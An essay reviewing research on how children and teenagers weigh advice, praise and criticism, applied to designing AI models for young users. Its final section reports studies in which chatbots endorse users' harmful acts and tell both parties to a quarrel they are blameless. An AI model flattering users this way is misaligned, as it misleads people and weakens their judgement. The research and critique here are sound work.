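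The change may take longer than that suggests. In *Epistemic or interpersonal?*, an experiment with 134 children aged 5 to 7, meanness still weakened 5-year-olds' trust in what an informant told them. The 7-year-olds were better at distinguishing between whom to learn from and whom to share with. The kind of cold assistant that Jiao and colleagues propose might therefore struggle to get a 5-year-old to accept a true correction, and a charming one might have more of its errors believed. Warmth seems to help candour with the youngest users, though this probably matters less by age 9.

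### Believing someone who keeps misleading you

Much younger children can also be very trusting. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (2010), Jaswal, Croft and colleagues had an adult hide a sticker under one of two cups and tell a 3-year-old it was under the other, for eight rounds. Of the 16 children who heard the false claims, nine never found a sticker, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Young Children Are Especially Trusting of Things They’re Told*. Other children saw the adult silently put an arrow on the wrong cup, and they soon learned to look under the other one.

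The two kinds of experiment conflict less than they seem to. In the standard kind, two adults give different answers and the child only has to choose between them. In Jaswal's, children heard from only one adult and had to overrule that adult on their own. A child alone with an assistant is in much the same position. This gives people who favour referring children to adults an argument that holds even if the adult is no wiser than the assistant, because a parent who disagrees with the assistant gives the child two answers to compare.

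*The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* raises another possibility, that the children who saw the arrow may have kept trusting the adult and decided that they had misunderstood the arrow. It is harder for a child to decide that they misunderstood "it's under the yellow cup". If so, the experiment is weaker evidence that children place special trust in speech, though the children who heard the statement still didn't get their stickers.

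In a second study, Jaswal and colleagues found that 3-year-olds were more likely to be fooled by a deceptive speaker they could see than by one they could only hear. A company making a talking animated character for very small children should therefore worry more about the character's mistakes than it would about those of a text chatbot, which has no face or voice.

### Why a reliable assistant may weaken checking

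Children can be careful by checking a claim themselves, as well as by choosing which of two speakers to trust. In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024) measured how much children checked claims after encountering falsehoods.

In the first study, 60 children aged 4 to 6 used a touchscreen to judge 12 statements about animals. Half the children heard only true statements, such as "Zebras have black and white stripes". The other half heard eight true statements and four plainly false ones, such as that zebras have red and green stripes. The children then heard a claim about aliens called zorpies: "All zorpies have exactly three eyes under their glasses". The screen showed 20 zorpies in dark glasses. Each child had to remove the glasses from at least one zorpie, and could check as many as they liked before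 deciding whether the claim was true.

Children who had heard only true statements checked 2.2 zorpies on average, while those who had heard some false ones checked 6.6. The typical difference between a child in one group and a child in the other was about one zorpie. The averages are further apart because some children in the second group checked all or nearly all 20. The effect remained when the researchers capped the highest counts at eight.

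A second study with 62 children aged 4 to 7 varied the share of false statements from none to 80%. This time, each statement was presented as a separate search result with its own voice. The more falsehoods children had heard, the more zorpies they checked, so they were judging the results as a whole rather than a single unreliable speaker. The older children, especially the 7-year-olds, adjusted their checking more strongly in response to the share of falsehoods.

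Every zorpie had three eyes, so nobody could catch a false claim. Orticio and colleagues therefore simulated what would have happened if some zorpies had not. As a simpler illustration, if two of the 20 zorpies break the rule, a child who checks two has a 19% chance of finding at least one of them, and a child who checks seven has a 59% chance.

Orticio and colleagues warn that "overly sanitized" environments may make children too trusting. An assistant that is nearly always right creates such an environment. If it gets one answer in 200 wrong, a child who asks it 50 questions has about a 78% chance of never receiving a wrong answer. If the child can recognize only one mistake in four, the chance of never noticing one is about 94%. A child who never notices a mistake has no reason to check the assistant's answers and stops checking them.

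That is sensible while the questions stay the same kind, since checking every capital city would waste time. But children carry the lesson over to new subjects, as they did from zebras to zorpies. An assistant can earn a child's trust on fractions and spelling, where it is excellent, and the child may then trust it just as much on "do my friends hate me?", where it has only the child's side of the story and may tend to agree.

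The studies don't establish that this happens over months with a real assistant. They tested children minutes after the false statements, which were blatantly wrong and contradicted by pictures on the screen. The mechanism also appears in adults. Orticio and colleagues cite research in which adults believed news headlines more when a larger share of the headlines in their feeds was true. An adult who has had 50 good answers from an assistant may well stop checking too.

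To help children learn to spot errors, a developer could openly offer a game in which one of three statements is false and the child has to find it. Secretly planting errors for the same purpose would be hard to justify because it would deceive the children. The assistant could also give children something to check. For example, it could ask a child to look at the last five messages they sent someone and count how many got an answer. A 9-year-old can do this, and the count is better evidence than the assistant has. This approach should appeal to people who want assistants to challenge younger users more, and it can be offered to adults too if the aim is a single standard.

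### Robots, voice assistants and chatbots

Children might judge machines differently from people. In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant* (Li and Yow, 2024), 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5 watched either a robot or a woman name familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly. *Robots vs. humans*, an account from their university, explains that each child met only one informant and then decided whether to accept new words from it. Children younger than about four and a half were more willing to accept words from a human who had made mistakes than from a robot that had, while older children distrusted both.

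Two other experiments support the same conclusion. *Living in a digital ecology* (Geng, Zeng and Huang, 2025), a study of 180 Chinese preschoolers, found that children judged robots and voice assistants on past accuracy but tended to trust even humans who had made errors. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026) reports that 3-year-olds hesitated to side with a competent robot against an incompetent human, while 5-year-olds sided with the robot.

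By contrast, in an experiment described in PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, children preferred the robot when it and the human had both been reliable, though older children leaned more towards the human. So it isn't settled which a small child will prefer when neither has made a mistake. But none of these experiments suggests that children ignore a machine's visible mistakes, and an argument for shielding them from machines in particular would need evidence that they do.

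A group of machines can be harder to resist. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) used a classic test by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people say aloud which of three lines matches a fourth. The answer is obvious, but in 12 of 18 rounds everyone else at the table gives the same wrong answer before the participant speaks. The study tested 60 adults, some alone, some with three people who were secretly working with the researchers, and some with three small humanoid robots. Adults were less accurate with the other people than alone, but the robots didn't lower their accuracy.

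The University of Plymouth's *Robots have power to significantly influence children's opinions* describes a test of 43 children aged 7 to 9. The children got 87% of answers right when alone and 75% when with robots. When the robots answered wrongly, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots'.

This study is unusually relevant because children and adults did the same task, and only the children gave way to the robots. It supports some difference in treatment by age. It doesn't show whether robots sway children more than classmates would, because no child did the task with human companions. Adults might also have yielded to bigger robots. And a chatbot is usually alone and on a screen, so contradicting it is much less awkward than contradicting three robots around a table.

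Children can also say a wrong answer without believing it. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* describes earlier versions of the test with human companions. In one, 85% of 3- to 5-year-olds went along with three classmates, compared with 42% of 6- to 8-year-olds. In another, children agreed aloud with adults about which line was longest, but relied on what they saw when they had to pick the longest line to build a bridge for a toy rabbit. A 9-year-old who types "ok, you're right" to an assistant may likewise be ending an uncomfortable conversation rather than changing their mind.

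Research on chatbots and older children is only beginning. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather ask about their health. They chose a doctor over a chatbot 98% of the time, and 60% chose a grown-up over a chatbot. Some explained their choices by how believable each source was, and others by what they thought technology or people could do. The children recognized that a chatbot is fast, and perhaps accurate, but can't feel or empathize.

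The near-unanimous preference for the doctor is encouraging for people who want assistants to refer children to adults, but 40% preferred a chatbot to a grown-up. A referral might work better if it named someone with relevant knowledge, such as a school nurse, instead of "a trusted adult". However, the choices were hypothetical, so nobody had to book an appointment or say anything embarrassing. They were also about health, and a quarrel with friends has no obvious equivalent of a doctor.

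Children also don't always choose the sources they trust most. Goldstein, Gattei and Calero (2026), in *Children’s learning preferences for platforms and human informants*, asked 123 fourth and fifth graders how they would learn about earthquakes and about "blickets", a word they were unlikely to know. In 74% of answers, the children chose a platform, such as Google or a book, over a person. Yet they rated people as more trustworthy and expected to enjoy learning from them more. The fact that 9-year-olds use assistants often is therefore poor evidence that they believe assistants over their parents.

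### Changing a belief after disagreement

When an assistant contradicts a child, the child has to judge whether the assistant is reliable and also decide how much to change their own belief. Langenhoff, Engelmann and Srinivasan studied the second task in *Children's Developing Ability to Adjust Their Beliefs Reasonably in Light of Disagreement* (2023). Children aged 4 to 9, and some adults, formed a belief and then met someone who disagreed and whose evidence was weaker than theirs, stronger, or equally good.

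With age, participants more often responded reasonably, by keeping their belief when their own evidence was stronger, switching when it was weaker, and suspending judgement when the evidence on both sides was equal. Suspending judgement was hardest for the 4- to 6-year-olds, who showed it reliably only in whether they looked for more information, not in what they said they believed.

Challenging children does more good and less harm as they get better at weighing reasons. Suppose an assistant disagrees with 100 children, of whom 90 are wrong and 10 are right. If 80% of each group give way whatever the evidence, the assistant corrects 72 children and talks eight out of a true belief. If they weigh the evidence, so that 90% of the mistaken children and only 30% of the others give way, it corrects 81 and misleads three. This is a reason against a simple rule of challenging younger users more,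 because the youngest are the least able to resist a mistaken challenge. It fits better with giving children more latitude as they mature, provided that latitude includes more open argument.

The danger persists into the teens. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (2026), by González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 14 of 22 secondary-school students came to accept a robot's wrong solution to a geometry problem.

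An assistant can help children decide how much to trust its view by explaining what the view is based on. In the case of the unanswered message, the assistant has read only one paragraph about friends the 9-year-old has known for years. Saying "I only know what you've told me" lets the child take that into account. When the evidence doesn't settle a question, younger children seem to do better at searching for more information than at saying they don't know, so "you could ask one of them tomorrow" may work better than "we can't be sure".

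In a study described in PsyPost's *Children begin weighing confidence in others’ opinions by age 8, study suggests*, children heard two witnesses who disagreed and had to identify the culprit. From about age 8, they reliably combined the accounts according to how confident each witness seemed. An assistant that always sounds certain will therefore sway an 8-year-old more than its evidence justifies. A 5-year-old may not notice the difference between phrases like "I think" and "I'm fairly sure", so the assistant may need to say outright that it is guessing.

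### When a question sounds like a correction

Children can read a good deal into a question, even though asking one seems like the gentlest way to challenge them. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget used to show a child two equal rows of counters and ask whether they had the same number. He then spread one row out and asked again. Many 5- and 6-year-olds said the longer row now had more, and Piaget concluded that they didn't understand number.

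In *The Potency of Context in Children's Cognition* (1974), Rose and Blank found that six-year-olds made fewer mistakes when asked a question only after the counters were moved, rather than both before and after. Samuel and Bryant found the same in *Asking Only One Question in the Conservation Experiment* (1984), with 252 children aged 5 to 8. A likely explanation is that when an adult asks the same question twice, a child assumes the first answer was wrong and tries another. Some later studies have not found the effect, so it may depend on the details of the task.

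Some children even defer to an adult over what they have seen for themselves. *The Quest for Truth* (2025) reports on children who heard an adult make a surprising claim, tested it and found it was false. Between 29% and 43% of them, depending on the kind of experimenter they had met, still endorsed the claim. As with the lines, some were probably being polite.

This is a problem for Kurian's proposal to challenge young children mainly through questions, and for any assistant that asks pupils to justify right answers. A 7-year-old who has written that 6 × 7 is 42 and is asked "Are you sure?" may well try 48. The assistant can prevent this by saying "Yes, 42. How did you get it?" If it doesn't want to reveal the answer yet, it can say that it asks for an explanation whether an answer is right or wrong. It would then have to do that consistently, or children would soon work out that being asked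 means their answer is wrong.

### What a full answer teaches

*The Double-Edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2011) examines the opposite choice, giving a child the answer. The researchers gave preschoolers a toy that could do four things, one of which was squeak. An adult told some children she would show them how the toy worked, then made it squeak. With the other children, she either made it squeak as if by accident, demonstrated the squeak and immediately broke off, or showed them nothing. The children then played alone.

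Children who had received the complete lesson played for less time and discovered fewer of the toy's other functions. Bonawitz and colleagues think the children reasoned well, because if someone who knows the toy sets out to explain it and shows only one function, there is probably only one to find. The interrupted lesson didn't have the same effect, presumably because the children could suppose that more was coming.

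The finding gives some support to withholding ready answers from children, but it also suggests a milder remedy, which is to answer and make clear that there is more to find out. The children's play narrowed because they had the impression that the lesson was complete. An assistant could tell a 9-year-old that people miss messages when they are having dinner and add, "That's one reason, and there are lots of others." The study included no adults, and an adult who gets a list of three explanations might also stop at three. The full lesson is better for a child who only wants to make the toy squeak.

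### Praise

Praise is the first form of sycophancy children meet, and they are quite good at discounting it. In *Young Children Use Statistical Evidence to Infer the Informativeness of Praise* (2018), Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues showed 4- and 5-year-olds one teacher who praised only a pupil's good tracings and another who praised good and bad ones alike. The children then treated the selective teacher's praise as the better guide to whether other work was good.

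These children understood, without any arithmetic, why a constant "yes" is uninformative. But unlike users of an assistant, they could see how both teachers reacted to bad work. A 10-year-old who shows an assistant only their own stories, and is told each time that the story is wonderful, can't tell whether it says that to everyone. They could find out by giving it a deliberately terrible story, as some adults on Reddit did with business ideas. A teacher could set that as an exercise.

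Praise can change what children dare to try, so seeing through it isn't the only protection they need. In *"That's Not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!"* (2014), Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues asked 240 children aged 8 to 12 to copy a Van Gogh painting. Each child then got a note, supposedly from a professional painter, that called the drawing "beautiful", called it "incredibly beautiful" or gave no praise. Afterwards the children chose which pictures to copy next from a mix of easy and hard ones.

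Children with low self-esteem chose easier tasks after inflated praise than after plain praise, while children with high self-esteem chose harder ones. Brummelman and colleagues suggest that praise such as "incredibly beautiful" sets a standard that insecure children fear they can't meet again. They also report that adults gave more inflated praise to children with low self-esteem, presumably to cheer them up.

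If the people who rate an assistant's replies have the same instinct, training will teach the assistant to give the most extravagant praise to the children most likely to be discouraged by it. A user who writes that all their friends hate them is likely to be one of these children. Many adults would think it kind to reply, "You're an incredible friend and anyone would be lucky to have you," though the assistant has no evidence for it.

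Brummelman and colleagues later followed 120 children aged 7 to 11 and their parents in *When Parents' Praise Inflates, Children's Self-Esteem Deflates* (2017). The more inflated praise parents gave, the lower their children's self-esteem tended to be later. That study only observed families, so something else about them could explain the link. The drawing experiment is better evidence of cause, but it tested only the effect of one note on one choice of pictures.

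Neither study compared children with adults, so neither can justify a special rule for children. In the experiment, the effect of inflated praise depended on self-esteem, which an assistant knows even less reliably than age. Plain praise for something specific avoids this problem, and an assistant can give it without knowing the user's age or self-esteem. It could tell a 10-year-old or a 40-year-old that the ending of their story was a surprise and that the middle drags.

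## How teenagers weigh advice and take criticism

Teenagers have a reputation for ignoring advice, but it matters a good deal whether they ignore good advice as readily as bad. Suppose an assistant tells a 14-year-old that one unanswered message doesn't show their friends hate them, and the 14-year-old isn't persuaded. The teenager may be stubborn, or may be sensible to doubt the assistant, since it has heard only one side.

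### Noticing when you are guessing

Moses-Payne, Habicht and colleagues (2021), in *I know better! Emerging metacognition allows adolescents to ignore false advice*, used a computer game to test 107 young people from London schools, mostly in disadvantaged areas. Thirty were aged 8 or 9, 41 were 12 or 13, and 36 were 16 or 17. In each round, 68 aliens of two colours appeared for three-quarters of a second. The player said which colour was more common, then marked how sure they were on a scale from "total guess" to "totally certain". In half of the 80 main rounds, a "space advisor" then gave an answer, and the player could switch.

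The advisor was right 70% of the time. The game kept adjusting its difficulty so that players of every age were also right about 70% of the time, which prevented older players from winning through better visual perception.

If the player and the advisor are equally accurate and their errors are independent, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. At 70% accuracy, only the player is right in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of rounds, and only the advisor is right in another 21%. A player who always defers to the advisor will therefore be right 70% of the time, the same as one who never does.

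A player can beat 70% only by noticing when they are guessing. Suppose half of their answers feel certain and are right 90% of the time, while the other half feel like guesses and are right 50% of the time. If they keep the certain answers and take the advisor's word on the rest, they will be right 90% of the time on one half and 70% on the other, or 80% overall, without getting any better at counting aliens.

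Psychologists call this insight into one's own thinking metacognition. Moses-Payne and colleagues measured it by how well players' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, adjusting for how well they could tell the colours apart. The 8- and 9-year-olds had the least insight, and the two older groups had about as much as each other. The youngest also followed the advisor most, and when the advisor disagreed with them, they gave way about as often when they had been right as when they had been wrong. The older players gave way less, mainly because they rejected more bad advice. Their better insight statistically accounted for their better use of advice.

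The evidence for this is fairly thin. The 12- and 13-year-olds resisted false advice better than the youngest group, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and the gap between the youngest and the 16- and 17-year-olds could be chance. The analysis linking insight to advice was secondary, and Moses-Payne and colleagues want it replicated. They also tested no adults, so we can't tell from the game whether a 16-year-old handles advice as well as a 40-year-old. But if the pattern holds, the big change comes between 9 and 13, and a rule that treats everyone under 18 alike draws the line at the wrong age.

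The 12- and 13-year-olds were also the most confident group, though no more accurate than the others. An assistant that took a firm tone as a sign of knowledge would give in to them too easily.

An assistant could have users commit themselves before they hear its advice, as players did in the game. It could ask a 13-year-old "How sure are you, and what makes you think so?" before giving its own view, so that the teenager has something to compare that view with. A 9-year-old would probably get less from the question and need the assistant to explain more of its reasons.

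Real assistants, though, aren't equally good at everything. If one is right 99% of the time at algebra, a player who is right 90% of the time when certain should still defer to it, because the assistant will be right in about 92% of their disagreements. But it may be no better than the teenager at judging whether a group of friends hates someone. Using its advice well therefore takes some knowledge of what it is good at, and the game didn't test that knowledge.

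### When experience can correct the advice

Moses-Payne and colleagues cite some earlier experiments in which adolescents ignored false advice as well as adults did, and in one case better. Participants typically got one piece of advice at the start about which option to choose, then kept choosing and learned from the results.

Advice can distort that learning. In the standard model, which *Developmental Changes in Learning* sets out, a learner adjusts their estimate of an option after each result by a fraction of the surprise. Someone who has heard that the option is good may magnify the pleasant surprises and shrink the unpleasant ones. Suppose they count good results double and bad results half, and the option really pays off half the time. Their estimate *Q* will settle where the upward and downward pulls balance:

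0.5 × 2 × (1 − *Q*) = 0.5 × ½ × *Q*, which gives *Q* = 0.8

So an option that works half the time looks as if it works 80% of the time. A student who has heard that rereading is the best way to revise could keep believing it despite a run of poor marks.

If adolescents distort the results of their choices less than adults do, bad advice from an assistant should wear off faster in them, which would count against protecting them more than adults. Moses-Payne and colleagues suspect instead that adolescents find out sooner that advice is bad because they try more of the options. Both explanations depend on adolescents being able to test the advice. A 14-year-old can test advice about flashcards on the next vocabulary quiz. But if an assistant agrees that their friends hate them, they may start avoiding those friends and never see the evidence that would prove it wrong.

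### Whose opinion moves them

Teenagers seem more easily swayed than adults by opinions they can't test. Knoll, Magis-Weinberg and colleagues (2015), in *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence*, asked 563 visitors to the Science Museum in London to rate the risk of everyday acts, such as crossing on a red light or cycling without a helmet. After each rating, the visitors saw one that supposedly came from a group of adults or a group of teenagers, and then rated the act again. A computer had in fact generated these group ratings at random.

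| Age | Average first rating (0 to 10) | How far they moved towards the group | Which group moved them more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 6.2 | 33% | Adults |
| 12–14 | 5.6 | 27% | Teenagers |
| 15–18 | 5.2 | 18% | No clear difference |
| 19–25 | 5.1 | 12% | Adults |
| 26–59 | 5.5 | 7% | Adults (borderline) |

On these figures, a 10-year-old who rates crossing on a red light a 4 and then sees that the group rated it an 8 would move to about 5.3. A 13-year-old would move to about 5.1 and a 40-year-old to about 4.3.

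Moving further towards other people's ratings isn't necessarily a fault. If their judgement is as good as yours, the best estimate is halfway between, and even the youngest visitors moved only a third of the way, so the adults may have moved too little. The visitors also knew that the ratings had no correct answer, so changing one didn't mean giving up a fact. But on this evidence, an assistant that often agrees with users' fears would pull a 13-year-old's beliefs further than a 40-year-old's. This is one of the few results so far that supports extra care with younger users through a direct comparison with adults.

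The evidence that 12- to 14-year-olds listen more to teenagers than to adults is much weaker. The published coefficients imply that they moved only slightly further towards teenagers' ratings (about 29% of the way) than towards adults' (25%). Knoll, Leung and colleagues (2017), in *Age-related differences in social influence on risk perception depend on the direction*, repeated the experiment with 590 people. The younger participants listened more to teenagers only when the teenagers rated something as riskier than the participants had. Knoll, Gaule and colleagues (2020), in *Neural correlates of social influence on risk perception during development*, tested girls aged 12 to 14 and women aged 23 to 29. The girls again changed their ratings more than the women did, but both groups moved further towards adults' ratings than towards teenagers'. A company that gave its assistant a teenage persona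 to win over 13-year-olds would be relying on a finding that didn't hold up, and would also be misleading them about what they were talking to.

In their first ratings, visitors aged 12 to 18 didn't judge the acts to be clearly less risky than older adults did, so they gave little sign of feeling invulnerable. If a 15-year-old mentions climbing on a roof, they probably already know it's dangerous, and it might be more useful for an assistant to ask who else will be there than to explain the danger.

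The experiments seem to conflict on whether adolescents are easier to sway than adults. Adolescents were easier to sway in Knoll's museum study, but about as hard or harder to sway in the learning experiments. This is probably because the learners could check the advice against their own results, while the museum visitors had nothing to check it against. The museum study also measured opinions about risk, which are partly matters of taste. A teenager alone in their bedroom with an unanswered message is more like the museum visitors, because they can't check advice about it, at least until they see their friends the next day.

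### The same teenager, calm and upset

How well a teenager reasons also depends on the state they are in. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* reviews research on what psychologists call the maturity gap. In a study of more than 900 people aged 10 to 30, logical reasoning and memory reached adult levels by about 16, while self-control and thinking ahead, especially around friends, kept maturing into the twenties. The review also reports this gap in a study of more than 5,000 people of the same ages in 11 countries, so the pattern is unlikely to be unique to American teenagers.

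These are averages, and some 16-year-olds control their tempers better than some adults. Still, the gap suggests that an assistant needs to know more than a user's age. A 16-year-old may reason about as well as an adult when choosing between chemistry and art on a quiet Sunday, but may not at midnight after a quarrel, with friends watching the group chat.

The rule from earlier, that an assistant should go along with a user whose chance of being right is higher than *H* / (*H* + *C*), shows how age and situation can combine. Suppose a user wants help with a message that ends a friendship. Sending it by mistake would do 3 units of harm, and obstructing a message that should go would do 1, so the user needs to be more than 75% likely to be right. Here are some invented figures:

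| | Calm | Furious |
|---|---|---|
| 16-year-old | 90% | 60% |
| 35-year-old | 90% | 80% |

Both users pass when they are calm, but only the adult passes when furious. An assistant that went by age alone would have to obstruct the 16-year-old even when they are calm, or else help them when they are furious. With different numbers, the furious adult would fail too, and many adults have sent angry late-night messages that they later regretted.

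The assistant could obstruct the 16-year-old without refusing, by writing the message and suggesting they wait until after breakfast to send it. It doesn't have to change what it says about the friend, because being upset affects how well people choose more than what they are entitled to know. It can't reliably read anger from text, but it can ask whether they want to send the message now or just get it written.

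### Criticism that comes with a reason

*Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known experiments on how to disagree with teenagers. It proposes that some pupils ignore useful criticism because they are unsure why the teacher gave it. A page of red ink may mean that the teacher takes the pupil seriously, or that the teacher thinks the pupil is stupid. A Black pupil with a white teacher may also worry that the teacher is prejudiced.

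The first experiment involved 44 pupils aged 12 and 13 at an American middle school, half of them Black and half white, all with average grades of B or C. Each wrote an essay about a hero. Their teachers, who were all white, criticised the drafts as they normally would. The researchers then attached one of two notes in the teacher's handwriting, and the teacher did not know which pupil got which. One note said the comments were there to give the pupil feedback. The other said they were there because "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them". Psychologists call criticism framed this way wise feedback. The pupils could then choose whether to revise the essay.

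The published percentages work out to these numbers of pupils who revised:

| | Ordinary note | High-expectations note |
|---|---|---|
| Black pupils | 3 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| White pupils | 7 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

After adjusting for sex, teacher and the quality of the first draft, Yeager and colleagues estimated that 17% of Black pupils revised with the ordinary note and 71% with the other, though the unadjusted difference was only four children. Across both groups, 10 of 22 pupils revised with the ordinary note and 16 of 22 with the other. If the notes made no difference, an unadjusted gap at least that large would still occur about one time in eight. The adjusted analysis gave stronger evidence of an effect, but it did not show that the effect differed between Black and white pupils.

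The next year, the teachers required a new group of 44 to revise. Black pupils who got the high-expectations note scored 11.9 out of 15 on the revised essay, compared with 9.5 for those who got the ordinary one (again after adjustment). White pupils' scores didn't clearly change. Among both Black and White pupils, those who got the high-expectations note made about five or six of their teachers' suggested corrections on average, compared with two for those who got the ordinary one. Black pupils who had trusted their school least beforehand benefited most from the high-expectations note.

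In a third experiment, which didn't involve teachers, 76 students aged 14 to 18 at a public high school in New York spent about 15 to 20 minutes at a computer. Some read statements, presented as coming from older students, that teachers criticise people they believe in. Black students who read these statements finished the semester with grades 3.7 points higher out of 100 than Black students who hadn't, while white students' grades didn't clearly change. That is a surprisingly large effect for such a short exercise, and a sample of 76 can easily produce one by chance.

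Yeager and colleagues summarize earlier laboratory studies of university students that tested each part of this feedback separately. Among students who faced a negative stereotype about their ability, neither high standards alone nor assurance alone improved motivation. Putting praise before the criticism didn't help Black students either. This suggests that opening every correction with a compliment may be a poor approach for assistants, and it fits the finding that lavish praise can discourage insecure children from attempting hard tasks.

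There has been little replication. Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2017) reported longer-term benefits for Black pupils from a note they received at about 13, but these may have been pupils from the original experiments. The clearest independent attempt is *Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (2024), in which 94 American undergraduates got either a wise note or a control note, and the original effect didn't appear. The undergraduates trusted their instructors from the start, so the note may have had little mistrust to remove. That would fit the theory, but almost any failure to replicate in a group that was doing fine would fit it too.

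Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback*, still describe the benefits as potentially "transformative", though they call the past field experiments small-scale. They have developed a course on the method for teachers, and think it best suits those with adolescent or older students, because trust becomes more of an issue at that age. Their largest pilot, with 36 teachers, measured how the teachers took to the course and whether they felt more confident, but not whether their pupils learned more.

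### Respect, and why lectures fail

Yeager, Dahl and Dweck (2018), in *Why Interventions to Influence Adolescent Behavior Often Fail but Could Succeed*, give a broader explanation for why teenagers resist adults. They think puberty makes people more sensitive to status and respect, where respect means getting the rights you expect in your position. A programme that tells a 15-year-old how to behave may imply that they can't work it out themselves, and they reject the advice because they feel insulted.

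School programmes have a disappointing record with teenagers. Anti-bullying programmes had a small average benefit up to about the age of 12 or 13, with an effect size of 0.13, meaning the average child in a programme did better than about 55% of children outside it. From eighth grade, when American pupils are about 13, the effect fell to 0.01, which is almost zero. This comparison is better than most because it used studies that had tried the same programme at several ages. Obesity programmes showed a similar decline, and in many of them the older pupils gained more weight than pupils who were not in a programme.

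The decline with age may have causes other than disrespect. Habits may be harder to change by 15, or the lessons may be more boring. The three psychologists accept that existing data can't settle which explanation is right, and point to other kinds of evidence. In one study, young people considered a principal who had suppressed a pupil's critical article in the school newspaper. About half of those aged 8 to 12 thought the principal should have respected the pupil's right to publish it, compared with nearly three-quarters of those aged 14 to 16.

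A direct test of wording used adults. Researchers asked people to swallow a spoonful of "medicine", which was really Vegemite, a strong-tasting yeast extract. Some heard "you might consider taking the medicine" and others heard "just take the medicine". Those who heard the polite version ate 60% more. The polite wording worked better on people with more testosterone, including those who had just received it as a nasal spray, and testosterone rises steeply at puberty in both sexes. Teenagers may well be more sensitive to tone than adults, but the experiment directly showed that adults dislike being ordered about too, so a respectful tone is a good default for everybody.

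A respectful tone can also go wrong if it makes the facts vague. An assistant should still tell the 16-year-old who plans to stop their epilepsy tablets "don't stop tonight" rather than "you might consider continuing".

Another approach is to give teenagers something to investigate. *Narrative Matters*, an article on the manosphere (online communities that promote hostile ideas about women), observes that lecturing rarely changes an adolescent's attitude. It suggests helping young people look into the motives of the content's creators, some of whom defraud their own followers. If a 15-year-old repeats an influencer's claim that university is a scam, an assistant could ask what the influencer sells. It should also explain what the evidence on graduates' earnings shows, because a claim can be true even if the person making it is selling something.

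### A different reply to the 14-year-old

No one in these experiments received criticism from an AI assistant. The closest study so far is the small one in which most of the secondary-school students accepted a robot's wrong answer in geometry, but it tested whether they gave way, not whether they took criticism well. So what follows is an inference from how young people respond to teachers, strangers and imaginary space advisors.

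The original reply to the 14-year-old sympathised, asked what else could explain the silence, and told them to think of three things. A version that takes this research into account might be:

"That sounds like a rotten evening. I don't think one unanswered message shows that they hate you, but you know them and I don't. I'm questioning it because it's a big thing to decide about your friends, and I think you can find out whether it's true. How were they with you earlier this week? If you're still not sure tomorrow, you could ask the one you trust most."

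The assistant now gives its view and says how little it knows, so the 14-year-old can weigh that against their own confidence. It gives a reason for disagreeing, as the teachers' note did. It no longer demands three explanations, which reads like homework. Its suggestion to ask tomorrow lets the teenager decide at a calmer time and test the belief. These changes make the reply more like the one to the adult, which also said "you know these people and I don't".

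The sentence of assurance is the weakest part. A teacher who writes "I know that you can reach them" has read the pupil's work for months. Even so, Yeager and colleagues left out pupils with the highest and lowest grades because the note might not have seemed believable to them. An assistant that has read one message has almost no evidence of what the user can do, and if it tells every user that it believes in them, the assurance gives them no information about their own ability. In the reply, the assistant therefore says only that the user can find out, which is true of nearly anyone who can talk to their friends. With an essay, the assistant can give a better-supported assurance by pointing to a good paragraph and saying that the rest could be like it.

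Wise feedback also depends on why the person thinks they are being criticized. Suppose a company sets its assistant to challenge minors more than adults, and a 14-year-old knows it. They can then explain any disagreement by saying that the assistant argues with them because they are a kid. That would be partly true, so the assistant couldn't honestly deny it. If it challenged adults just as readily, it could honestly tell the 14-year-old that it would say the same to anyone.

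## What agreeable and answer-giving AI does to its users

Researchers have tested how flattering assistants affect people, but nearly always with adults. Anyone writing rules for how an assistant should treat 14-year-olds has to guess how far the results apply.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

The best-known experiments come from Stanford. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts in which people asked a Reddit forum whether they were in the wrong and the forum decided they were.

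The models sided with the poster in 51% of those Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. One poster had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park with no bins. ChatGPT blamed the park and called the poster "commendable" for looking for a bin (O'Brien, 2026, *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’*).

The headline result, that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, seems to refer to percentage points rather than a relative increase. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models' rate was reported as 48% higher. The published chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate, and The Decoder gives those differences as 38 to 55 percentage points, so the average model seems to have endorsed the user about 87% of the time. With a relative increase of 48%, the rate would have been about 58%.

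That rate excludes replies that gave no clear verdict. A typical model gave one in only 885 (29%) of its 3,027 replies to requests for advice.

Models from 2026 still have the problem. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, described 1,000 conflicts to models from both sides and counted how often a model told both people they weren't in the wrong. In one conflict, a 15-year-old was angry that their mother had gone out for drinks without making dinner. The model told each of them that they weren't in the wrong.

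Researchers usually test models through an API, the interface programmers use. Klem and Peters also tested the consumer apps and found them generally more sycophantic. DeepSeek was an exception, as its app cleared both sides of blame in 43% of conflicts, compared with 82% through the API. Teenagers who use the apps may therefore encounter more sycophancy than most published tests suggest.

### What one agreeable conversation does

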